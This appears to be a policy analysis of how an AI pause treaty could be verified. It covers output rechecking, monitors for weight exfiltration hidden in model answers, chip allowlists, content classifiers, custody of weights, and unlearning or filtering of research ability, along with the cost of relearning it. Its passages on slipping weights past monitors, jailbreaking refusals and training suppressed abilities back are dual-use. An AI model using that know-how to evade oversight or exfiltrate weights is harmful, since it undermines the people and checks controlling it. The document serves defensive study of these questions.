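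Rechecking can confirm that the logged answers came from the declared model, but it cannot show that the chips did nothing else. To address this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors record the time and a short fingerprint of all data entering and leaving the data centre. If inspectors later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs accounted for that traffic. An undeclared job would leave fingerprints that matched nothing in the operator's records. Inspectors would still have to check whether the declared jobs were permitted.

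### Leaks hidden in ordinary answers

Rechecking also helps contain the weights. A busy commercial service can't work within a limit of 1 GB a day, and someone who controls its server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by choosing among plausible words according to a code. Rinberg and colleagues point out that these choices differ from the ones the seed would produce. If inspectors recheck the answers, a thief can hide information only among the small differences that rounding would cause anyway.

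On a model with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that this would cut the information a thief could smuggle out to less than 0.5%. In their example, a service that sends out about 1 TB of data a day could leak a 1 TB model in one day without checks, but would need more than 200 days with them. If the thief could compress the weights to one bit each, the 200 days would fall to 25. That gives investigators time to act on other evidence, but is much shorter than a ten-year pause.

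False alarms are a serious problem for this method. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 10⁻² (1%) in their abstract and as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their introduction. If the rate applies to each token, a 1% rate would produce a false alarm in nearly every 500-token answer, while a 0.01% rate would produce one in about 5% of such answers.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr tested the method on four models, raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. At least 98% of honest sequences of 250 answers set off an alarm. This is a harsh test, because Rinberg and colleagues deliberately left each operator to decide how to combine evidence from many tokens.

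Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine the evidence across whole answers. They first calibrate the monitor by measuring how often honest answers contain mismatches that rounding can't easily explain. The monitor then starts with a score of one, raises it after each answer with such a mismatch, lowers it after each answer without one, and sounds the alarm if the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, however long monitoring lasts, provided that the prompts and software stay similar to those used for calibration. A change in what customers ask for could require a new calibration.

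The monitor caught every simulated thief who did not know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew the seeds could imitate rounding errors more closely. On one model, the monitor failed to detect them within 250 answers even when they leaked about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, the fleet of 30,000 agents described earlier would need more than five years to leak 1 TB, or about eight months if the thief compressed the weights. A monitor that ran for months might still catch the leak, since 250 answers is a short test. But the fleet could leak one megabyte of training code in about three minutes, so the method protects weights much better than know-how.

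Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody can tamper with the logs or the checking computer, and they exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access to the hardware. These assumptions suit a company that fears a hacked server. Under a treaty, the company that owns the hardware is also a suspect, so inspectors would have to control the logs and the checking computer, and choose the sample in a way it could not predict.

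### Chips that run only approved models

An allowlist enforced by the chips would block undeclared models from running, so inspectors would not have to rely on detecting their use afterwards. When an operator loaded a model, a secure processor attached to the chip would compute a fingerprint of the weights and compare it with a list signed by the treaty's technical body. If the fingerprint was not on the list, the chip would refuse to run the model. Small changes to the weights, which can get a model past a list of banned models, would not work here because the changed model's fingerprint would not be on the allowlist. However, a hospital or bank that adapts a model to its own data would need approval for every new version.

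Scher and Thiergart also rate this kind of restriction as "Medium" and say it would need two to six years. They describe a processor that inspectors could fit to existing chips, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if opened. They think one version could be ready to install in less than two years. The processor could also withhold each batch of requests from the chip until a filter had approved its content. Scher warns that the closest precedent, copy protection on films and software, has a poor record. Chips would also have to report which model they were running, which is difficult because companies keep their hardware and software designs secret.

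A more limited technology is closer to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes secure areas on chips that certify which model produced a given answer, and estimates that companies required to use them could comply within two to three years. Amazon and Google already offer this kind of secure computing to customers who rent machines, but not through their services that run AI models for customers. Anthropic and OpenAI document no such feature. A certificate would show only what ran in the secure area, so inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

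### Checking what people use the model for

Operators can check content with classifiers, usually smaller models that scan the traffic for rule violations. Scher would apply them to users' prompts, the model's answers and its use of tools. Tool use is especially informative here because an agent doing training research has to use tools to start training runs and read their results.

AI companies already use classifiers against other kinds of misuse. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their classifiers, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of inference by 23.7%. A successor that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused 0.05% of real users' requests and added about 1% to the cost. Scher and Thiergart's estimate that treaty classifiers would add less than 10% to the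 cost of inference therefore looks realistic.

The error rates are harder to transfer, because few customers ask about nerve agents but many write code that resembles training research. A retailer might use the same software libraries as a frontier laboratory to train a small model that predicts sales. Scher and Thiergart note that a ban on all cybersecurity content would be easier to enforce than a ban on content for offensive operations, because the narrower rule requires a judgement about purpose. A rule that allows the retailer's work but forbids the laboratory's requires the same kind of judgement, wherever the treaty draws the line. People can also evade classifiers, so a clean record does not prove that a facility has complied.

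Suppose custody covers services that handle 100 million ordinary coding requests a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged request, so can check 96 in an eight-hour day. The first two rates in the table are Anthropic's. The third is an assumption for a subject that is harder to separate from ordinary work.

| Share of ordinary requests flagged | False alarms a day | Reviewers needed each day |
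|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50,000 | about 520 |
| 0.38% | 380,000 | about 4,000 |
| 2% | 2,000,000 | about 21,000 |

These reviewers would mostly read innocent code. If a forbidden project sent 10,000 requests a day and the classifier caught half of them, the project would account for about 1.3% of flagged requests at the middle rate and about 9% at the lowest.

A treaty can reduce this workload by accepting that the classifier will miss most forbidden requests. Scher and Thiergart note that a serious project needs many requests, and that finding even one would expose a major breach. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 1% of forbidden requests, but also only one ordinary request in 100,000. The project's 10,000 requests a day would still produce about 100 flags, among 1,000 false alarms, and a dozen reviewers could read them all. Nobody has shown that a classifier for training research can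 achieve these rates, but the example suggests that developers of treaty classifiers should focus on reducing false alarms, even if many more forbidden requests are missed.

A company that trains small models every day would also set off false alarms repeatedly, while most customers would never set off any. Inspectors could examine such a company once, record what it does and raise the classifier's threshold for that work. They would then need to check from time to time that the work had not changed.

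### Secrets and privacy

The developer's own engineers are best able to judge a flagged request, but their employer has an interest in dismissing it. Inspectors from a rival country have no such interest, but they would be reading foreign companies' private code. Scher and Thiergart suggest a compromise in which one country would write the classifier and the other would run it without being able to see how it reached its decisions. The classifier would return only "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee, working on computers with no outside connection, could then read the rejected requests.

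Scher and Thiergart admit that this last step may be hard to arrange without leaking sensitive information. A committee might prevent leaks with a dozen reviewers, but not with thousands. At higher volumes, the developer's staff could sort the flagged requests first, and the committee could recheck a random sample of those the staff dismissed, much as financial auditors sample a company's accounts.

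To check the model's identity, inspectors need a trusted copy of the weights, but the copy can stay in the same facility, on a computer that both sides have examined and that reports only how well the answers match. The fingerprints of network traffic reveal little about its content until the operator has to explain the traffic from a particular period. Even then, a computer could make the comparison without showing the text to anyone.

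Users would lose some privacy under any of these arrangements. Rechecking requires stored prompts, which may include medical or legal matters, and a treaty could not simply exempt such material, because violators could disguise their prompts as medical or legal. The treaty could instead limit storage to a few weeks and let people read only flagged requests, but a short storage period would make it harder to investigate a violation discovered years later. Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from military sites and other computing, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to AI.

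### Who holds the weights

Leaving the weights with the developer would be simplest, because the developer has the staff to run the model and may already have classifiers in place. OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show that a developer can restrict the use of its own models as well as their training. In July, it restored a model only for limited, monitored use. In September, it said it would pause tool-using inference by its most capable models, along with other training and evaluation. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. But OpenAI chose these restrictions itself and could decide when to lift them. Under a treaty, a rival government would need its own evidence that the chips had stopped.

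A national government could secure the models better than a company could, and could punish staff who broke the rules. But governments are the most likely violators of a pause, and a ministry that ran the facility would have every model it needed for a breakout, along with the people who knew how to use them. State custody makes most sense as protection against companies, criminals and foreign spies, and does little to reassure the other parties to the treaty.

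A joint body could share control of the machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals under which a large training run could start only after all required parties had signed it cryptographically. The same idea could apply to inference, with chips needing a licence signed by both powers and perhaps renewed every week. If one government expelled the inspectors, the other would stop signing, and the chips would shut down when the licence expired. That would interrupt use of the model, but the government that held the building might still extract the weights from the hardware.

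Scher and Thiergart mention a more speculative design that would make seizure less useful. Most of the model would run in ordinary data centres, while a small part, such as one layer, would run only in a central facility under inspection. No one could produce an answer without the central facility, so inspectors would know about all use of the model. If the facility stood in a neutral country, a government that seized its own data centres would get an incomplete model. The design would slow the model because every new token would require an exchange with the central facility. Over 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, the round trip takes about 10 milliseconds, which would reduce an agent's speed from 50 tokens a second to about 33. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the design would fail if someone could easily reproduce the missing part.

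### Copies outside custody

All of these measures depend on access to the chips. A copy made before custody began, or any open-weight model, can run on an unmonitored cluster, where no licence, log or classifier will affect it. Scher says monitoring the content of inference would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the clusters able to do the forbidden research. Barnett agrees that monitoring would have to reach even small clusters, but doubts that this is practical.

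The best reply is that custody still denies violators the largest and best-supplied facilities. Scher makes a similar argument for inspecting training code on monitored chips, which he considers worthwhile because those chips would include the ones in all the largest data centres. Without custody, a violator with room for only 75 agents on its hidden chips could run 30,000 in a declared data centre. Custody would force it to get the agents' work past the classifiers or build a large hidden facility, which inspectors and informants would be more likely to discover.

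How much this denial matters depends on what the violator is trying to recover. Custody would hardly slow a violator who was rebuilding published methods with a hidden copy or a good enough open-weight model. Losing access to the big data centres would hinder a search for unpublished methods more, but part of that effect would come from the training rules, which already restrict experiments there.

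## Removing research ability by further training

Supervised custody protects only the copies that inspectors can reach. A model that has lost its research ability could run anywhere, even on chips nobody inspects. How well removal works as a safeguard therefore depends on how hard it is to restore the ability.

### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Refusal training, the most familiar way to stop a model from doing something, trains the model on examples in which it declines forbidden requests. The ability stays in the weights, so users can often reach it with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Unlearning changes a finished model to try to erase the ability itself. Before training, a developer can also remove the relevant text from the training data so that the model never acquires the ability.

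Some methods called unlearning work more like refusal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between methods that aim to remove knowledge and methods that only suppress its effect on the output, and adds that many of the first type may only suppress it in practice. Suppression may be good enough for customers who reach a model through a company's service, because they can't change the weights. But a treaty aimed at governments needs real removal, because a government with its own copy of the model can change the weights.

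### How unlearning works, and how quickly it wears off

The simplest form of unlearning, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. The developer picks a "forget set" of texts and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts them worse. This can ruin the model's other skills, so developers usually also train it in the normal direction on a "retain set". Together, the two steps minimise

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

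where θ stands for the weights and the two terms on the right measure prediction error on the two sets. The minus sign rewards errors on the forget set, and those errors can grow without limit. Ren and colleagues report that gradient ascent is very sensitive to its settings and can badly damage a model's general usefulness. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, add that such methods are notoriously unstable in large models.

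Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. It trains the model to shift these numbers in a random direction when processing text from the forget set, so the later layers receive little useful information. On other text, it trains the model to keep the numbers close to their original values. Ren and colleagues class this approach as suppression.

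Relearning tests show that some of these methods remove little. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares RMU with two other methods on Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The forget set covered biology and came from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge related to dangerous weapons. None of the three methods withstood 200 further training steps of eight passages each. For RMU and one of the others, even training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the original scores. The third method, K-FADE, resisted training on Wikipedia text better but failed when the model was trained on related biology papers.

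Newer methods have slowed relearning without preventing it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes an addition to existing methods that lowers the accuracy a model regains on biology and cybersecurity questions, even when the models being compared had forgotten the same amount beforehand. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that had by far the best overall score among eight methods in one test on a three-billion-parameter model. The score combined how much the model forgot with how well it kept other knowledge. The method still did worse after the researchers trained the model once on the data it was meant to forget.

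### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Filtering removes the relevant text from the data before training starts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text on biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pre-training documents. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

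O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what they had missed, using 305 million tokens of related scientific text. This took about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer Nvidia chip. The filtered models had still not fully recovered the missing knowledge when the test ended, whereas attackers can typically undo other safeguards within several hundred training steps. Full recovery would therefore take more than 305 million tokens, but the test doesn't show how many more.

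Even so, if the dropped documents were of average length, the filter removed about 42 billion tokens, and the attackers put back less than 1% of that amount. The comparison is rough because much of the dropped text was harmless. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Good data would be much easier to get for AI research, because public archives are full of papers and training code.

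Dropping whole documents also wastes text, since a forbidden passage may sit inside an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. In one version, the model could read the flagged tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for larger ones.

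Filters miss some unwanted text, and a large model may learn from it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a method that tolerates some labelling mistakes by collecting unwanted knowledge in a removable part of the network. In their experiment on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved part. On some of the other text, they switched that part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining text could change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. In a similar experiment with Spanish as the unwanted subject, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changed the reserved part once that part had specialised, which suggests why the method tolerates missed labels.

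The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology to get back to the level of an ordinary model. A strictly filtered model needed the same amount, and one treated with RMU needed 13 million. The original corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the model needed about two-thirds of that amount to relearn the subject, which suggests that it really had lost most of the knowledge.

### Distilling an unlearned model

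Filtering and localisation don't help with models that already exist. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) apply ordinary unlearning to a finished model, then train a new network with random initial weights to imitate the result. The new network learns the unlearned model's behaviour, but not the ability that remains hidden in that model's weights.

One of their experiments shows that two models can behave alike while one keeps far more of an ability in its weights, which is why the fresh start matters. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically the same, even on Korean text. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A network that started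 from random weights and was trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing. They mix its weights with random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here N is the noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. The damaged network then learns to imitate the unlearned model. A higher α makes relearning slower, but repairing the network takes more compute. At the strongest settings, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data.

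Lee and colleagues report that this takes 60–80% as many training steps as retraining. In every step, the old model also has to produce the outputs to imitate, which adds about a third to the computation if both models are the same size, so the total is 80–107% of the computation for retraining. The method more clearly saves labelling, because unlearning needs labels for only about 0.01% of the training data.

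The table compares these experiments. MMLU is a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Experiment | Largest model, in parameters | What the researchers removed | Effect on other skills | Resistance to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering documents | 6.9 billion | Knowledge related to biological threats | No loss observed | Still resisting after 305 million tokens |
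| Rathi and Radford, filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | Medicine | No noticeable loss in other subjects | Ten times that of a leading unlearning method |
| Shilov and colleagues, localisation | 254 million | Biology | Same as a 5% cut in training computation | 92 million tokens of biology |
| Lee and colleagues, distillation | 100 million | Korean; multiplication and division | Usually within 5% of the unlearned model | Close to a model that never learned them |
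| Lee and colleagues, distillation | 2 billion | Biology and cybersecurity | MMLU score 4.88% lower | Better than unlearning alone |

The last row is the most realistic test of distillation, but its result is the least impressive because other methods balanced resistance and general knowledge about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the model's original training data.

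### From facts to a skill

No published experiment appears to have tried to remove machine-learning engineering from a model while keeping ordinary programming. The closest attempts targeted programming as a whole. In *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), researchers cut out the parts of a network that mattered most for code. They could not tell whether the model had lost the principles of programming or only the ability to handle prompts that look like code, and they did not test whether it could relearn what it had lost, because of the expense. *Reveal and Release* (2025) reports that a model could no longer solve any of a set of Python exercises after unlearning its own answers to similar ones, but could still solve school mathematics problems.

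*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) describes a method that needs no training. Prompts that call on the same skill produce similar values inside the network, so software can recognise and block them. In most of the tests, which included Python, performance fell by over 80% on the target skill and by less than 10% on other skills. But someone with the weights could presumably leave out the blocking step. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) targets only outdated knowledge of software interfaces, which is closer to a set of facts than to a skill.

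All but the last of these experiments separate programming from everything else. A treaty would have to separate one kind of programming from the rest, which is harder because the two share most of the same skills. Someone who repairs a failing training run needs to know some machine learning, such as how to split a model across chips or what a healthy error curve looks like. They also need to read error messages, guess the cause and test that guess, as any programmer does. A model can learn these general skills from millions of programs that have nothing to do with AI.

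O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language. Research ability fits neither description well. The best evidence that developers can remove a skill comes from Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models, which lost multiplication and division but could still add and subtract. Even there, unlearning put addition and subtraction at risk. Before any distillation, the better of the two unlearning methods they compared left a model that solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems, and the other, RMU, left one that solved 62%. The problems also came from an artificial dataset that sorts neatly into two groups, unlike software engineering tasks.

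Removing only the specialised knowledge might not hinder reconstruction work much, because a violator can supply that knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the abstract that contained each answer. Adding circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of forbidden subjects much as RMU does, stopped the models from using the abstracts. But every combination of defences failed once attackers trained the model on related text and also supplied the abstract.

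O'Brien and colleagues are somewhat reassured that anyone able to search for harmful information could read it without a model. This is less reassuring for AI research, because a violator who already has the old papers wants help with the months of work it takes to turn them into a working training program. A model that never learned about machine learning may still be able to do much of that work if given the papers.

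### What would remain of a coding assistant

A developer could try to remove only the knowledge and skills specific to training large language models. Ordinary customers would hardly notice, since few of them do such work. But the model could still read the manual for an unfamiliar software library and write code that uses it, a skill customers rely on every day. A violator could use that same skill to have the model work with the tools used in frontier training.

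Removing all machine learning skills would give more protection but make the assistant less useful. Hospitals could no longer use it to build a program that sorts X-rays, and retailers could no longer use it to forecast sales. The developer could also remove the ability to program graphics chips, use numerical methods and coordinate many computers, but weather forecasting, computer games and large databases depend on these skills too. The assistant might then still maintain websites and payment software, but it would have lost many of the uses that make a strong coding model valuable.

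The strict definition of unlearning makes the conflict hard to avoid. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term, defines an unlearned model as one approximately equivalent to a model retrained without the forget set, the text to be removed. If that text also contributed to some wider ability, an unlearned model has to lose that contribution too. For example, code for training models probably teaches a model something about programming in general. A method that keeps this benefit may be useful, but under the strict definition it is editing or suppression, and relearning undoes suppression most easily.

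### What relearning would cost a violator

Suppose a violator wants to restore an ability to a model with 50 billion active parameters and uses 300 million tokens, about the length of O'Brien and colleagues' attack. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this takes

$$6\times(5\times10^{10})\times(3\times10^{8})=9\times10^{19}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is about a hundredth of the 10²² at which the MIRI draft requires a report, and sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed could do the training in an hour and a half. 300 million tokens would probably be more than enough to restore an ability that a developer had only suppressed, but the filtering experiment shows that the same amount may not be enough to teach an ability the model never had.

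Sixteen H100s could not train every weight of a model that nearly fills their memory, because training needs memory for more than the weights. The violator could still train the model with low-rank adaptation, which freezes the weights and trains small matrices added to each layer. Lizzo and Heck note that this method reduces the number of values to train by several orders of magnitude. O'Brien and colleagues used it in two of their four training attacks.

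The localisation experiment allows a rough estimate of what it would take to relearn abilities that are really missing. Shilov and colleagues used two-thirds as much biology text as the corpus contained, plus an equal amount of other text. If the same proportion held for a model with 50 billion active parameters trained on ten trillion tokens, relearning would require the following.

| Share of training text removed | Tokens removed | Computation to relearn | Time on sixteen H100s | Status under the MIRI draft |
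|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 billion | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 days | No report needed |
| 1% | 100 billion | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 29 days | Needs inspectors' approval |
| 10% | 1 trillion | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 months | Above the cap for old models |

Even a perfect narrow removal would therefore be easy to reverse without reporting anything. Removing a tenth of the training text would delay a small secret project for most of a year, but a removal that broad would ruin a coding assistant. The estimate comes from a model about 200 times smaller than the one in the table, so it could be wrong. The delay could be shorter, because larger models tend to learn from fewer examples and a violator may be satisfied with partial recovery. It could also be longer, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering leaves larger models relatively further behind.

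### Retraining and distillation under the pause

To filter or localise research ability, a developer has to train the model from the beginning. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, that takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the level at which the draft bans training, so the parties would have to grant an exception. Any such run would also keep a frontier training team, its code and its data in working order, while the pause is meant to let that know-how fade. Filtering would be much easier to require before a pause, when large runs are still legal, but developers who earn money from coding models have little reason to do it voluntarily.

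Localisation also risks a leak, because the full model exists until someone sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues see this as an advantage, since one training run provides a full version for trusted users and a restricted version for everyone else. A treaty could put the full version in supervised custody and let people use the restricted one freely. But if an official copied the full version first, the expensive training run would have given a violator the model that the parties wanted to avoid.

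Distillation at full strength would also exceed the limits. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, it would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the compute used to run the old model. Training a new network from random weights would therefore break the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Starting from a damaged copy of the old model would presumably count as further training of that model, which is capped at 10²³ FLOP.

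Two versions that use less compute would be lawful. A developer could distill the unlearned model into a smaller one. If the smaller model had 10 billion active parameters and trained on five trillion tokens, its training would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP and producing the larger model's outputs would take another 5 × 10²³. The project would therefore need approval but no exception. The smaller model would probably be weaker at everything. The developer could instead repair a lightly damaged copy using 0.015% of the original amount of text, as Lee and colleagues did in their most realistic test. If the original data were ten trillion tokens, this would take only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the extra protection might be modest.

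### How an inspector could check removal

An inspector can better test the modified model by training it on the removed ability and measuring how fast the ability returns. The inspector learns little from seeing the model fail at AI research, since Lee and colleagues' bilingual model also seemed to know no Korean.

The training text strongly affects how much forgotten content a model recovers. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests several mixtures on models that had unlearned a set of facts. A model could seem robust when attackers trained it only on retain text, yet recover most of the forgotten content when they added text from the forget set. An inspector should therefore use real training code and papers, mixed with other text. Lee and colleagues also try several learning rates, which control the size of each weight update, and report the worst case. At 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per attempt, inspectors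 could test about a hundred settings for 10²² FLOP.

Researchers often give every model the same small amount of training, which is useful for comparing methods but not for certifying one. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents and at most 500 steps, and cautions that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Under a treaty, inspectors would instead need to keep training the model until the ability returned and record how much training that took. They could then convert that amount into days on an unmonitored cluster. If the ability had not returned when they ran out of time, they would know only a minimum for the training required, since tests cannot show that a more skilful attacker would also fail.

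Researchers can test whether a model still has facts that were supposedly removed by training it on some of them and asking about the others. If it answers correctly, it probably still had those facts in its weights, because the training did not supply them. The test is less conclusive for skills, because a model that practises repairing some training programs may learn something new that helps it repair others.

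Inspectors could instead compare the model's relearning speed with that of a similar model that never had the ability, as Lee and colleagues did. No such model exists at frontier scale, and training one would break the ban. The test also produces a model that can do AI research again and a collection of text that makes it relearn quickly. Inspectors would have to run the test inside a custody facility and erase both afterwards.

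Even if a test shows that a modified model has lost its research ability, hidden or public copies of the original may remain. Capability removal can therefore protect against a violator only where deletion or escrow has also worked, and there the violator already couldn't get the original. The benefit of removal would be a safer substitute for ordinary users.

It would also fit well with supervised custody. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* reports that an operator who keeps control of the weights can repeat K-FADE's changes after each round of training with little compute. A bank could have the operator adapt a model to its records and suppress research ability again before returning the model to service. Users who can only send prompts could not reverse the suppression by training, so even a shallow method would reduce the load on classifiers and reviewers. A government that seized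 the facility could still reverse it within hours.

### Capping code in new models

The 5% cap on code in Scher's example is meant to keep new models from developing research ability. Checks on the accompanying limit on test scores would probably include training the model further.

A limit of 5% looks too loose to keep a model from learning to program. Biology made up only 3.7% of the text in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, and the model still learned enough biology to make removing that knowledge worthwhile. Models can also learn from fragments, and Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, acquired basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages. A limit that counted only program files would miss code in articles and forum posts, and would not affect papers that explain training methods in words and equations.

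A percentage limit on code also allows more code as the total amount of text grows, which an absolute limit would prevent. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the draft would allow, a developer could train a model with 50 billion active parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, of which 167 billion could be code. With 10 billion active parameters, a developer could use the same computation to train on 16.7 trillion tokens, of which 833 billion could be code.

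Developers or users could also train the model on more code after the inspection. A run just below the reporting threshold may use 1% of the computation of the largest lawful training run. If it trained only on code, it would add a fifth to the amount of code the cap allowed, and sixteen H100s could finish it in about a week. The cap would therefore have to cover all later training, including runs too small for anyone to detect.

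The two rules would have to rely mainly on the score limit, and a low test score leaves a model's actual ability uncertain. They might still slow the spread of new research assistants among developers who obey the law. But they would not affect retained models, which were trained without the data cap. If people could still use those models freely, a violator would have no reason to use the weaker new ones.

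## Banning AI-assisted training research

A ban on AI-assisted training research would let people keep existing models' weights but forbid anyone with a copy from using them for research on AI training. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already restricts much of this research, whether humans or AI models do it, so a separate rule about AI is worth having only if it covers something the draft misses.

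### What the MIRI draft restricts

Article VIII restricts improvements to general-purpose AI training that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically cut the computation required. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in AI chip manufacturing, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal if it does not advance general abilities.

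Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary here because a cap on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve. They assume that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one H100 could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years, and the limit on undeclared clusters would be far too high. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

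A Research Controls division, with a representative from each party, would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and let the division review it. Banned research would have to stop, and the parties could not assist it, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or by providing "controlled tools or chips". The list is long because a project might span several countries. If a company in one country hired an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, each government would have to stop its own part.

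Article IX would give each government an agency that explains the rules to researchers, punishes violations and receives reports of accidental discoveries. The article would also let US and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Scher and colleagues also recommend incentives, citing a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

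### What a rule about AI adds

Using a model to do banned research already violates Article VIII, because it requires governments to prevent such research by "any entity" in their territory. A separate ban on AI assistance matters for research that people may lawfully do themselves.

A government might let twenty people study training methods under supervision because inspectors can follow what they do. An AI agent writing 50 tokens a second produces about 3.2 million words a day, which would take about 27 inspectors a full working day to read. The parties could keep the research slow enough to supervise by allowing it but forbidding AI assistance.

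The draft also requires no report for training runs below 10²² FLOP, and training a small language model by a known method is not restricted research. But a violator can use small runs to practice much of the engineering for a large one, and a retained model could set up hundreds of them. A rule on assistance would make the model's help illegal, although inspectors would rarely see it happen.

The draft doesn't make clear whether it covers reconstruction work. Article VIII refers to "improvements" and "advancements", and someone who restores a method from 2026 can argue that they have improved nothing. Others could reply that the restored method dramatically reduces the computation needed compared with methods still in use. The Research Controls division could settle the matter by clarifying the definition, but explicit wording in the draft would avoid the dispute.

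The parties could instead forbid all reconstruction, even without AI, but that would affect historians of computing, teachers, and retired engineers who write down what they remember. A rule limited to AI assistance would leave them alone while still restricting the help that could shorten breakout time most.

### Three possible wordings

Negotiators could define the forbidden assistance by the research it serves, the software it produces or the model that someone could eventually train. For illustration, the three versions might read:

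- **Research rule:** No person shall use an AI model to carry out or assist restricted research, whether controlled or banned.
- **Software rule:** No person shall use an AI model to write, adapt, repair or operate software that trains general-purpose AI models.
- **Pipeline rule:** No person shall knowingly use an AI model to develop or restore the means of training a model that this agreement forbids, or of matching such a model with less computation, whether or not the methods are new.

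The table applies them to five cases.

| Use of a model | Research rule | Software rule | Pipeline rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a medical classifier | Allowed | Allowed, unless the classifier is an adapted general-purpose model | Allowed |
| Moving a training pipeline to new chips | Unclear, because the methods stay the same | Forbidden if the pipeline trains general-purpose models | Forbidden if the user knows it is for a forbidden model |
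| Writing faster inference code | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed, unless the user knows it is for a forbidden pipeline |
| Summarising published papers | Forbidden if it assists restricted research | Allowed | Forbidden if the user knows it is for a forbidden pipeline |
| Rebuilding a lost frontier pipeline | Unclear, because nothing is new | Forbidden | Forbidden |

It is unclear whether the research rule covers rebuilding a lost pipeline, even though the risk of such rebuilding is the main reason to have a rule. The status of inference code is also unclear, because the drafters' commentary covers it but the article does not mention it. Faster inference would let a hidden cluster run more agents. It would also speed up the part of post-training in which a model writes many answers and receives rewards for the correct ones.

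The software rule is the easiest to apply because an inspector can examine a program without asking why someone wrote it. However, a hospital that adapts a general-purpose language model to its own records could no longer use AI to write the training code. The rule also has a loophole, because someone violating the pause could lawfully have a model turn 200 old papers into a detailed specification and then have engineers write the program by hand.

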